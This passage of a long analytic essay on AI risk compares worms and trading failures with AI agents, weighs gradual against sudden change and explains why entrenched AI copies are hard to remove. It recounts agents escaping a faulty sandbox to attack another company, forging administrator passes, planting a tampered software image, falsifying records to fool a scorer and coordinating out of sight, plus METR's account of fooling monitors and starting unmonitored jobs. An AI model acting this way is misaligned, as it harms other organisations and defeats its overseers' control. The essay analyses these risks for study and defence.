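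Some firms normally absorb sudden selling by buying contracts and reselling them later the same day. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examined the records of every account in this market and found that these firms' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

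The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had almost fully recovered. In the meantime, investors had made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, as prices fell, the fastest traders kept trading in the same pattern as on the previous three days, though the market could no longer cope with it.

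On 1 August 2012, customer orders triggered a function that Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had stopped using in 2003. The function was still on one of the company's eight servers because a technician had failed to copy new software to it. It kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled the orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

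Knight had some warning. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw an unusually large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.

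The technology team then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. In the model, c can't be negative, but a hurried response to a misunderstood problem can make the problem grow. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect the system, so a simple rule might have saved most of the money.

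### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

AI agents are unlikely to spread as fast as Slammer. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than 100 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Sending that much data over a 100-megabit connection takes 72 minutes.

AI agents are closer to matching Code Red's speed. In the Palisade experiment that ended in India, a model made three moves in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy kept making another copy in that time, the population would double about every hour and grow more than 256-fold in an eight-hour night. The targets were easy, so this is close to a best case for the agents. The Toronto worm had to explore its network. It made about 20 copies in a week, which implies an average doubling time of about a day and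 a half if it started from one copy. Its network had only 33 machines, though, so it may have grown faster at first and then begun to run out of targets. Anthropic's researchers expected a self-copying system on household devices to double in days. A doubling time of one day is therefore a reasonable assumption for a worked example, though nobody has measured how fast such agents would double on the real internet.

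Slammer and Code Red are also too simple to be a good guide to how a response to AI agents would go. Each worm used one flaw, so one patch fully protected a machine against it. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, though the machine could be infected again. Patches would protect less against agents that, like the Toronto worm, find a new way into each machine, and filters might have less to recognise. Slammer was also easy to notice because its copies flooded the network. Agents that needed to stay on a machine to finish a job would have reason to avoid notice by using less of its capacity.

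On the other hand, every machine that Slammer infected could run it, while far fewer can run a capable AI model at a useful speed. Agents might therefore run out of new machines to spread to much earlier than the worms did.

The two financial cases are closer to agents that people are already running. OpenAI's agents in July caused harm without copying themselves, and OpenAI, like Knight, always had the means to stop its own system. In the Flash Crash, no single firm's program was the whole problem, but the exchange controlled the entire market and could pause it, which no operator can do for the internet.

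None of the four systems was intelligent, and only the worms were meant to spread or do harm. In each case, most of the spread or damage happened before the people responsible had worked out what was going on. Code Red came closest to being an exception, since experts understood it six days before it took off, but the owners of the vulnerable machines did not act on that knowledge.

### Spread in the physical world

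Responders have much more time when spread requires building new hardware. Suppose a factory full of robots could build a second factory and fill it with robots in a year, which would be extraordinarily fast. An eight-day delay would then let the robot population grow by about 1.5%. Responders could take weeks to decide what to do and still face nearly the same problem. A new factory would also be easier to find, because it needs land, deliveries and a power supply.

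Machines that are already built and connected offer no such protection, because control of them can spread as fast as software does. The cancelled flights and broken cash machines of 2003 were an accidental example. Code Red also crashed some routers and printers it could not infect, by sending them requests they weren't built to handle.

In a more recent example, European and American authorities warned in November 2026 about cyber incidents affecting industrial refrigeration systems. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), written by the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cites a count of about 10,300 such systems exposed to the internet worldwide. The example is useful even if no AI was involved, because someone who found the same weakness in all of these systems could try to reach every one of them within hours.

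The effects would take longer because a cold store warms up slowly, and its staff may notice before the food spoils. But the response could be slow too. If each system needed a visit, and 100 technicians each repaired three a day, repairing all 10,300 would take 34 days. Physical damage is also harder to undo than a bad trade, since spoiled vaccines can't be restored.

### Whether AI helps defenders as much

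The most serious objection to the model is that it assumes D and c stay fixed while the attackers improve, when AI also speeds up defence. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack, and reported that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. With a one-day doubling time, cutting the analysis from three days to three hours would mean growth of about 9% during that time instead of an eightfold increase.

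The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked them from processing the attackers' commands, so it had to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Other companies can avoid this delay by preparing a suitable model in advance, as Hugging Face recommends, though small ones may not have the hardware.

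Defenders can also use AI to remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". He added that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in its core in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is probably the best evidence that defenders are keeping up, although Horne expected attacks to increase sharply in the coming months.

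Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The two reports can both be right if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses that their victims had never fixed. But the rise had apparently begun about two months before Horne spoke, so the lack of an observed increase was less reassuring than it seemed.

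Finding flaws faster does little for someone who doesn't install the fixes. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. Even if most of the more than 1,000 Linux patches a month are minor and arrive in bundles, somebody has to test and install them. A published patch also helps attackers work out what the flaw was. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. That would be far faster than the 1.5% a day at which owners patched against Code Red, and fast enough for a threat that doubles daily, but not for another Slammer.

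The model also suggests that AI would help more in security software that acts on every machine than in speeding up a central team. If AI lets a central team remove copies 100 times faster, the team gains 6.6 doubling times. That is almost a week if the copies double daily, but less than seven hours if they double hourly. Software on every machine has no such limit, because the number of defenders grows with the number of machines. In 2003, Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators could not possibly respond to worms that spread as fast as Slammer, and called for automated defences of this kind.

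People have good reasons to be cautious about letting such software act alone. A defender who crashes a server by mistake causes the outage everyone was trying to avoid, while an attacker who does so loses only one target among thousands. So defenders test their fixes and ask for approval, and those steps don't get faster just because the analysis does. If analysis takes three days and approval takes one, AI that cuts the analysis to three hours reduces the total from four days to 27 hours. Speeding up the analysis further would save at most another three hours.

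Access to these defences is also uneven. A large company can put monitoring software on every computer and pay people to respond at night. The owner of an old TV box or a forgotten web server will probably do neither. AI could make well-run networks considerably safer and still leave enough neglected machines for copies of an agent to multiply on. Those copies could keep attacking the well-run networks from outside.

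## Whether gradual change is safer than sudden change

If the number of copies of an agent doubles every week instead of every hour, responders have time to work out what is happening before there are too many copies to remove. Slow change also lets people learn from one failure before the next. Some researchers have become less worried about AI for this reason, but people learn this way only under certain conditions, and slow change has its own dangers.

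### The learning argument

The argument that people can learn their way to safety has five premises:

1. Failures begin small enough to survive.
2. People notice them.
3. People can find the cause.
4. Somebody with the power to correct the cause does so.
5. The lesson still applies to the next system.

If all five premises hold, people correct most faults while AI systems are still too weak to do great harm. But if each premise held for 80% of failures, independently of the others, only about a third of failures would lead to a useful correction.

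A sudden transition can undermine every premise. An agent that gains several abilities at once may never go through a stage of causing minor trouble, so its first failure can be a large one. People may not notice even a large failure in time, as with the Slammer worm. The cause is also harder to find when many things change together. If an agent starts misbehaving after a developer changes ten features, the cause could be any one of the changes or any of the 45 possible pairs, whereas a single change would be the obvious place to look. People who act before they have found the cause can make things worse, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they spread a fault from one server to eight.

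The lesson may also be out of date by the time people apply it, and progress that is gradual for an engineering team can be sudden for a slower institution such as a parliament. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a company takes three months to correct a fault, the newest models can by then complete tasks 1.6 times as long. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the newest models can complete tasks 34 times as long.

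### When nobody recognised the system's power

Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system is more likely to be misaligned if its developers did not recognise its prepotence. Developers design safeguards for the system they think they have, and human survival would depend on their taking deliberate care. If they misjudged the system's power, that care would be based on false assumptions and would work only with some luck.

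The point about false assumptions also applies to much weaker systems, such as MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. In the safety analysis it gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing put the limit on this movement at 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and the analysis also left out MCAS's ability to act again each time the pilots countered it, so the analysis described a less powerful system than the one that carried passengers. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

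OpenAI made a comparable mistake in 2026 when it treated its package service as no more than a way to install software.

Safety reviews can make this problem worse. If developers hold back every system whose dangerous abilities they can see, the dangerous systems they release will be the ones whose abilities they missed. Critch and Krueger point out that this selection could favour systems that obscure what they can do, even without anything like intentional deception.

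When progress is gradual, each new model is only slightly better than the last, so assumptions that held for the last one are probably still nearly right. Some safeguards also don't depend on estimating the system's power. A test computer without network hardware keeps strong agents off the internet about as well as weak ones, whereas a monitor that looks for clumsy break-in attempts becomes less useful as the attempts improve.

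### The first attempt that matters

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that learning from failure must eventually stop working, even if AI improves slowly. "Before" is the period in which AI systems could not kill everyone if they tried, and "After" is the period in which they could. Researchers can learn from failed tests only Before, because a failure After would leave nobody to learn from it. Some method of aligning AI therefore has to work on the first attempt After, in conditions that nobody could fully test.

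Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it has real power with making a co-worker called Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing that it had real power, but an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about.

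An AI system's behaviour could change abruptly even if its ability rises smoothly. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at +1, a failed one at −1 and no attempt at 0. On average, it gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 50%. Testers could see perfect behaviour as that chance rose from 5% to 45%, then lose control when it reached 55%.

Others think people will learn enough beforehand. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment has turned out less difficult than people feared, because researchers can survive many failures and learn from them. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says researchers can practise on "model organisms",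 models they deliberately make misaligned in order to study misalignment. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science there, also favours improving safeguards step by step, but describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet superhuman.

More testing does not necessarily show whether a system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes that researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how relevant the results are. Results that depend on the same assumptions can also all be wrong at once. If ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if their errors are independent, but 30% if they always fail together for the same reason.

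The two sides disagree mainly about how similar Before and After will be. With gradual progress, the last system that people can safely test is closer in ability to the first one they can't. This helps a lot if dangerous behaviour depends mostly on ability, but much less if it depends on opportunity, because opportunity could still change sharply between the two systems.

Lawfare's review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence on this. OpenAI's agents broke into the company, which noticed, and they gained nothing on their test. A patient schemer would have kept quiet until it could succeed. Systems that misjudge their situation this badly will probably fail many more times before they can do irreparable harm. But these early failures may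 become rarer as the systems' judgement improves, and even if there are many, people may not learn from them.

### Loss of control without a shock

The learning argument assumes that there will be recognisable failures. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control without one. AI makes it easier to achieve measurable goals, such as lower reported crime, than the goals people care about, such as less crime. A police force that used AI to reduce reported crime might eventually do it by suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. Companies would have similar problems with profits, and legislators with approval.

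For a while, people would notice when the measures failed and correct them. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano, describes a war game in which drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it. The obvious solution is to check by satellite as well. But each correction teaches the systems to satisfy a more complicated set of checks, until only other AI systems can tell whether anything is wrong. People might never generally agree that things had gone badly wrong.

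The second half of Christiano's account ends in a sudden failure. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and these would pass tests because behaving well helps them gain it. They might do useful work for years. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems could fail and cause others to fail. This would be so dangerous because people would have gradually come to depend on these systems and could no longer manage without them.

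In the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. Carl Shulman replied that such in-between conditions are unstable, because people who still have fairly well-aligned AI will use it to improve alignment further and undo the damage, while people who have lost the power to do that will soon lose nearly all control. If Shulman is right, a long and comfortable decline is less likely than Christiano's first story suggests, but people could still pass the point of no return without noticing it.

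Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually lose power even if no AI system seeks it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because economies and governments need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, businesses would have less reason to provide what human workers and customers want.

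Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might need its citizens' cooperation less, as states that live on oil revenue do. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to them and their families. Automated forces could remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct an unhealthy one, because influence between institutions can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both policy and culture. Fixing a problem in one area can also create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, it solves an economic problem but leaves citizens financially dependent on the government, which used to depend on them.

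### Why slow change may meet less resistance

A slow transfer of control to AI agents can be harder to oppose than a sudden accident. An accident has a date, victims and usually a suspect, so people know what to be angry about, whereas each decision in a slow transfer makes sense to somebody. For example, a company lets an agent approve small purchases, then larger ones, because the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. Companies that refuse may lose business to their competitors. People may also be getting richer, which makes it hard to argue that anything is wrong.

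People who object late may have few allies. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything, counting the AI systems as "people", would oppose going back. This dependence would make it hard to remove the systems even if most humans wanted to.

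Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such accounts every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people have often changed the course of a technology by organising for or against it. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". If this is right, smooth technical progress could still produce sudden social change.

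The tobacco case supports both sides. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. People resisted a slow harm that a rich industry defended, but the decline took more than half a century, and millions died in the meantime. People also had advantages that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. Doctors could count the deaths, and tobacco companies never replaced the voters, juries and officials who eventually acted against them.

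The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly argument by analogy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They recommend that researchers focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their sample does not include *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* is at least partly the kind of study they recommend, because it describes specific dependencies, such as the share of output that goes to workers, which researchers could track to see whether the predicted change is happening.

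### How much slow adoption helps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society much as electricity did, which is a reason to expect plenty of time for correction. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains that they distinguish three stages. A new language model is an *invention*, a legal research tool built on it is an *innovation*, and the tool's adoption by most law firms is *diffusion*. They think AI has so far produced many inventions and a few innovations.

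In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and identifies speed limits at every stage. Products take time to improve through real use, and organisations must change before they benefit. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

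Adoption in 2026 fits this account only in part, because people now install AI quickly but there is less evidence that they reorganise around it quickly. Meta's Muse reached more than 10 million people in six weeks, and the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote rose from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. Both changes were very fast compared with factory electrification. But Anthropic builds Claude and employs people who are unusually good at using it. Many Muse users gave it no instructions in a given week, and even those who did may not have changed how they live or work.

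*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness in practice, and that adoption is slow in fields where safety is critical. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a different gap in the argument. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that was still at the first of the three stages. It had been invented but had not become a product, let alone spread through society, and it still harmed another company. Slow adoption by customers does not limit what AI does inside a laboratory with a faulty sandbox.

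Slow adoption helps with recovery. A hospital that still has staff who can work without AI can disconnect its agents for a week during an emergency. If adoption takes decades, many organisations will keep that ability for years, and an unplanned event during those years should do less lasting damage.

### Whether warning shots lead to correction

In response to the July 2026 disclosure, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 members promised to develop and share open security tools. According to Platformer, the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use leading American models to defend itself, but was mostly a lobbying effort to protect open models from regulation.

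People agreed that something important had happened but disagreed about its cause. The security company Bitdefender blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its tests and thought that talk of an AI "going rogue" missed the point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrowed the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some complex and tightly connected systems will produce accidents even if every part is well designed. Joshua Saxe, the co-founder of a security start-up, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that more capable models had made the failures of that testing matter. Bitdefender's explanation points to better isolation as the remedy, but Perrow's theory suggests that each new layer of protection could also create new ways to fail.

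Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the chance for former doubters to help plan a response, but asked how many similar events had gone unreported, which would keep people from learning from them.

The 737 MAX crashes show how a warning can fail even when it is widely known. A Lion Air plane crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, and within nine days the FAA had ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle such a malfunction. In December, the FAA estimated that without a permanent fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the planes' 30 to 45 years in service, or one every two or three years. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the Lion Air plane, killing 157 people.

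Aviation has long experience of learning from accidents, investigators who can examine the wreckage, and regulators with legal power to ground planes. Yet the planes kept flying after the first crash, because Boeing and the FAA thought that trained pilots would cope in the meantime. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. The grounding worked because only 387 planes were in service, all with known owners. If the second crash had made grounding impossible, regulators could only have grounded the fleet in response to the first.

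Ajeya Cotra, the METR investigator, fears that AI may soon be in that position. The agents in July made little effort to hide from human investigators, but they falsified some of their records to fool an automated scorer. Cotra thinks that later agents could cover their tracks better, and that companies might patch only the visible symptoms, so the next serious failure may come without such a clear warning. In August 2026, she expected that within about six months the best agents would be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. Her forecast is a judgement, and better monitoring could prove it wrong. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model that showed no sign of sophisticated concealment.

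Preventing smaller failures can also remove warnings, as Christiano noted in 2019. Suppose that nine in ten serious failures are medium-sized and one in ten is catastrophic, so the next one has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. If people then learn to prevent 90% of the medium-sized failures but none of the catastrophic ones, that chance rises to 53%. They should still prevent the medium-sized failures, because those do harm. But a year with few failures would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, unless the same measures also work against catastrophic ones.

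Too many warnings can also be a problem. Critch and Krueger worry that if people raise too many concerns about human extinction that later prove unreasonable, others will stop listening. Describing exactly what happened helps prevent this. An investigator who reports that agents broke into one company and copied private source code can still be believed a year later, even if no larger disaster has followed.

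### When gradual change helps

Gradual change makes people safer when they can see the harm, someone responds to it, and they can reverse the steps already taken.

| Case | Could people see the harm? | Was there a working response? | Could they reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes, at once | Only after the second crash | Yes, by grounding 387 planes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, though OpenAI took eight days to notice | At Hugging Face within about two days; at OpenAI, late | Mostly, since OpenAI could stop its agents but could not undo the data theft |
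| Release of a model's weights | Often only after misuse | Limited, because users run their own copies | No, once others have downloaded them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Poorly, because living standards may rise | Weaker as institutions depend less on people | Less easily with each year of dependence |

These conditions matter more than speed alone. A developer that releases a model's weights after a year of careful steps still can't reverse the release, but a company that gives a new agent to thousands of staff overnight can withdraw it the next morning if the old procedures still work.

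People can control some of these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest making slow harm more visible by tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A falling human share would not prove that anything was wrong, but it would give people something to debate before the change was complete. Slowing development would give companies and governments longer to act on each lesson before the next generation of systems arrives, though the benefit would depend on how they used the time. The FAA had 132 days between the two crashes and had identified the danger, but it allowed the planes to keep flying.

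## Why an established system is hard to remove

Once regulators decided to ground the 737 MAX, they could do it quickly because they knew who owned every plane, parking a plane stopped it completely, and passengers could fly on other planes. People who ask why nobody can just unplug a dangerous AI system often picture an even simpler case, in which the system runs on one computer with one cable.

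Cutting the power to a computer stops any AI model running on it. To shut down an embedded AI system this way, people have to find every copy and have authority over every machine that runs one. They also have to remove whatever would let the system start again, such as stored passwords, and accept the loss of something that others may depend on.

Finding every copy gets much harder as the number grows. If responders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they will find them all about 90% of the time when there are 10 copies, 37% of the time when there are 100, and almost never when there are 1,000. If the number of copies doubles daily, a single survivor could replace the other 999 in about ten days. The calculation is too pessimistic if the copies look alike, because responders who can reliably recognise one may then be able to find the rest.

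### The July clean-up at OpenAI

OpenAI was working under mostly favourable conditions in July 2026. It owned the machines that needed cleaning, and no customers used the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, ten days passed between the alert on 19 July and the shutdown of the last known version from that model's family.

Much of the difficulty came from files that agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, agents involved in the earlier activity had left signing-key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging administrator passes in a part of the package service that could be read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these files and used them to become administrators again. They could forge a new pass whenever they wanted one, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program running. Stopping every agent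 involved in the attack would not have removed the files.

Restarting a machine could even have helped the agents. From 9 July, some of them tried to replace a trusted software image, the template from which new test machines start, with their own version, and they planted it in the package service's cache. Any machine that later started from this version would have run the agents' code, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

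In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Disabling a repository blocks its use but keeps the contents, which investigators may need as evidence. OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage. Rebuilding is slow, but it means responders don't have to find every change that an intruder with administrator rights has made. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from the test environment.

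By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work that used the internal model's family, and they locked away the weights. Two days later, the company stopped training and running models derived from the main one. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI was looking for its own models on its own machines. This version was probably just easy to overlook, as nothing in the company's account suggests that it was hiding.

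Agents had also left material outside the company. They had stored credentials and attack files in a stranger's account on another firm's storage service, and had put pieces of private data in public Hugging Face datasets. Deleting a public file doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Conficker and the limits of authority

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, is a better guide to cleaning up computers that belong to many different owners. In October 2008, a month before anyone detected the worm, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited. In January 2009, 30% of Windows systems were still vulnerable, according to *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. By then the worm could also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. It turned off Windows updates on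 the machines it infected and blocked access to popular security websites.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how machines infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at 250 new web domains every day. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these domains, while defenders had to block them all. An alliance called the Conficker Working Group did so, with a few lapses, even after a new version of the worm raised the number to 50,000 a day. The domains belonged to registries all over the world, and local laws sometimes made blocking them difficult, according to SecurityWeek.

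The group largely cut the worm's creators off from it. Infected machines contacted the defenders' servers instead, so the defenders could see the internet addresses of most of these machines. But they could not use this connection to send a removal program, because the worm accepted only updates signed with its creators' secret key, so they had to rely on the machines' owners to remove it.

The number of infections kept growing until around the end of 2010, when the worm seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. Asghari and colleagues found that it then fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over the domains. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to 1,000.

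The fix was well known throughout this time, but it did not reach the people who needed it. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings and that others got infected again soon after cleaning their machines. Some providers may also have seen little reason to spend money on removing a worm that nobody controlled any more. Owners of unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, fearing that an update would disable their software. Patching also did not stop the worm from spreading through weak passwords, which Dark Reading (2012) reports had become one of its main routes. Microsoft counted 1.7 million infected machines at the end of 2011.

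Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so the owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than average to replace them. Asghari told CIO (*Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*) that these people "might remain infected forever". The Conficker Working Group (2010) said its biggest failure was not getting infected machines cleaned.

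A working off switch might have helped, but the Mozi botnet is a discouraging precedent. Mozi spread among routers, video recorders and other small devices from 2019. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that removed the original infection and took its place. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, not far below the roughly 17,000 that other researchers had counted in 2022. Each infected device carries a copy of the program and a list of other infected devices, so Mozi can keep spreading without an operator.

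Governments can get authority over other people's machines, though usually only within their own borders. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,200 American computers under court warrants. The FBI used the malware's built-in self-delete command.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They want the federal government to be able to order the shutdown of dangerous AI tools quickly (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Such a law could settle a dispute with an American developer that refused to act, but it would be much less useful against copies of an AI system on machines abroad or on unidentified machines.

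The Conficker worm's creators had abandoned it, and it could not invent new ways to survive. Capable AI agents might move to other computers when responders came close, as human attackers do. But Conficker used so little of a computer's capacity that an owner could tolerate it for years, which would be difficult with a large AI model.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An AI company has more of the hardware an agent needs than almost anyone else, but it also has authority over that hardware. METR studied this setting in its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March.

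According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR considered separately whether agents would attempt this, whether they had the skills, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. On the first question, it relied mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power. The most likely motive was therefore to complete a task, or appear to. In an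 example from 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an agent had to use a particular AI model through an account that had run out of credit. It searched online for a free model and used that instead.

METR judged the agents' skills using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about their own use of agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring. 80,000 Hours reports that the company's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. But with only 32 plans, a model with some skill at this could also score near chance.

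Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that an agent could use an employee's normal permissions to start an unmonitored cloud job large enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. He expected the company to catch a misaligned model within days, or at most weeks, because the model would have to take many suspicious actions to achieve anything important.

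Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a company could read that reasoning as it could have read Rein's notes. This is probably the strongest reason to accept METR's reassuring finding, but it applies only where such monitoring is switched on. OpenAI was not running such monitors on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR also has less evidence about the other three companies, because Rein tested only Anthropic's systems from the inside.

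The events of July fit both halves of METR's conclusion fairly well. The agents organised and attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, but they did not withstand a determined shutdown once staff understood what was happening. (They were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, because OpenAI had started them itself. Only their activities were unauthorised.)

Two details are less reassuring. About 1,200 agents coordinated on the message board, even though such systems had seemed weak at strategy a few months earlier. OpenAI also made a serious effort to shut agents out of the package service on 5 July, but agents were back online within three days through a different flaw. METR's finding depends on the company knowing what it is trying to shut down. On 5 July, the leaders of OpenAI's response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

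The July records provide little evidence about how well agents would resist shutdown, because METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down about a week before OpenAI's main response.

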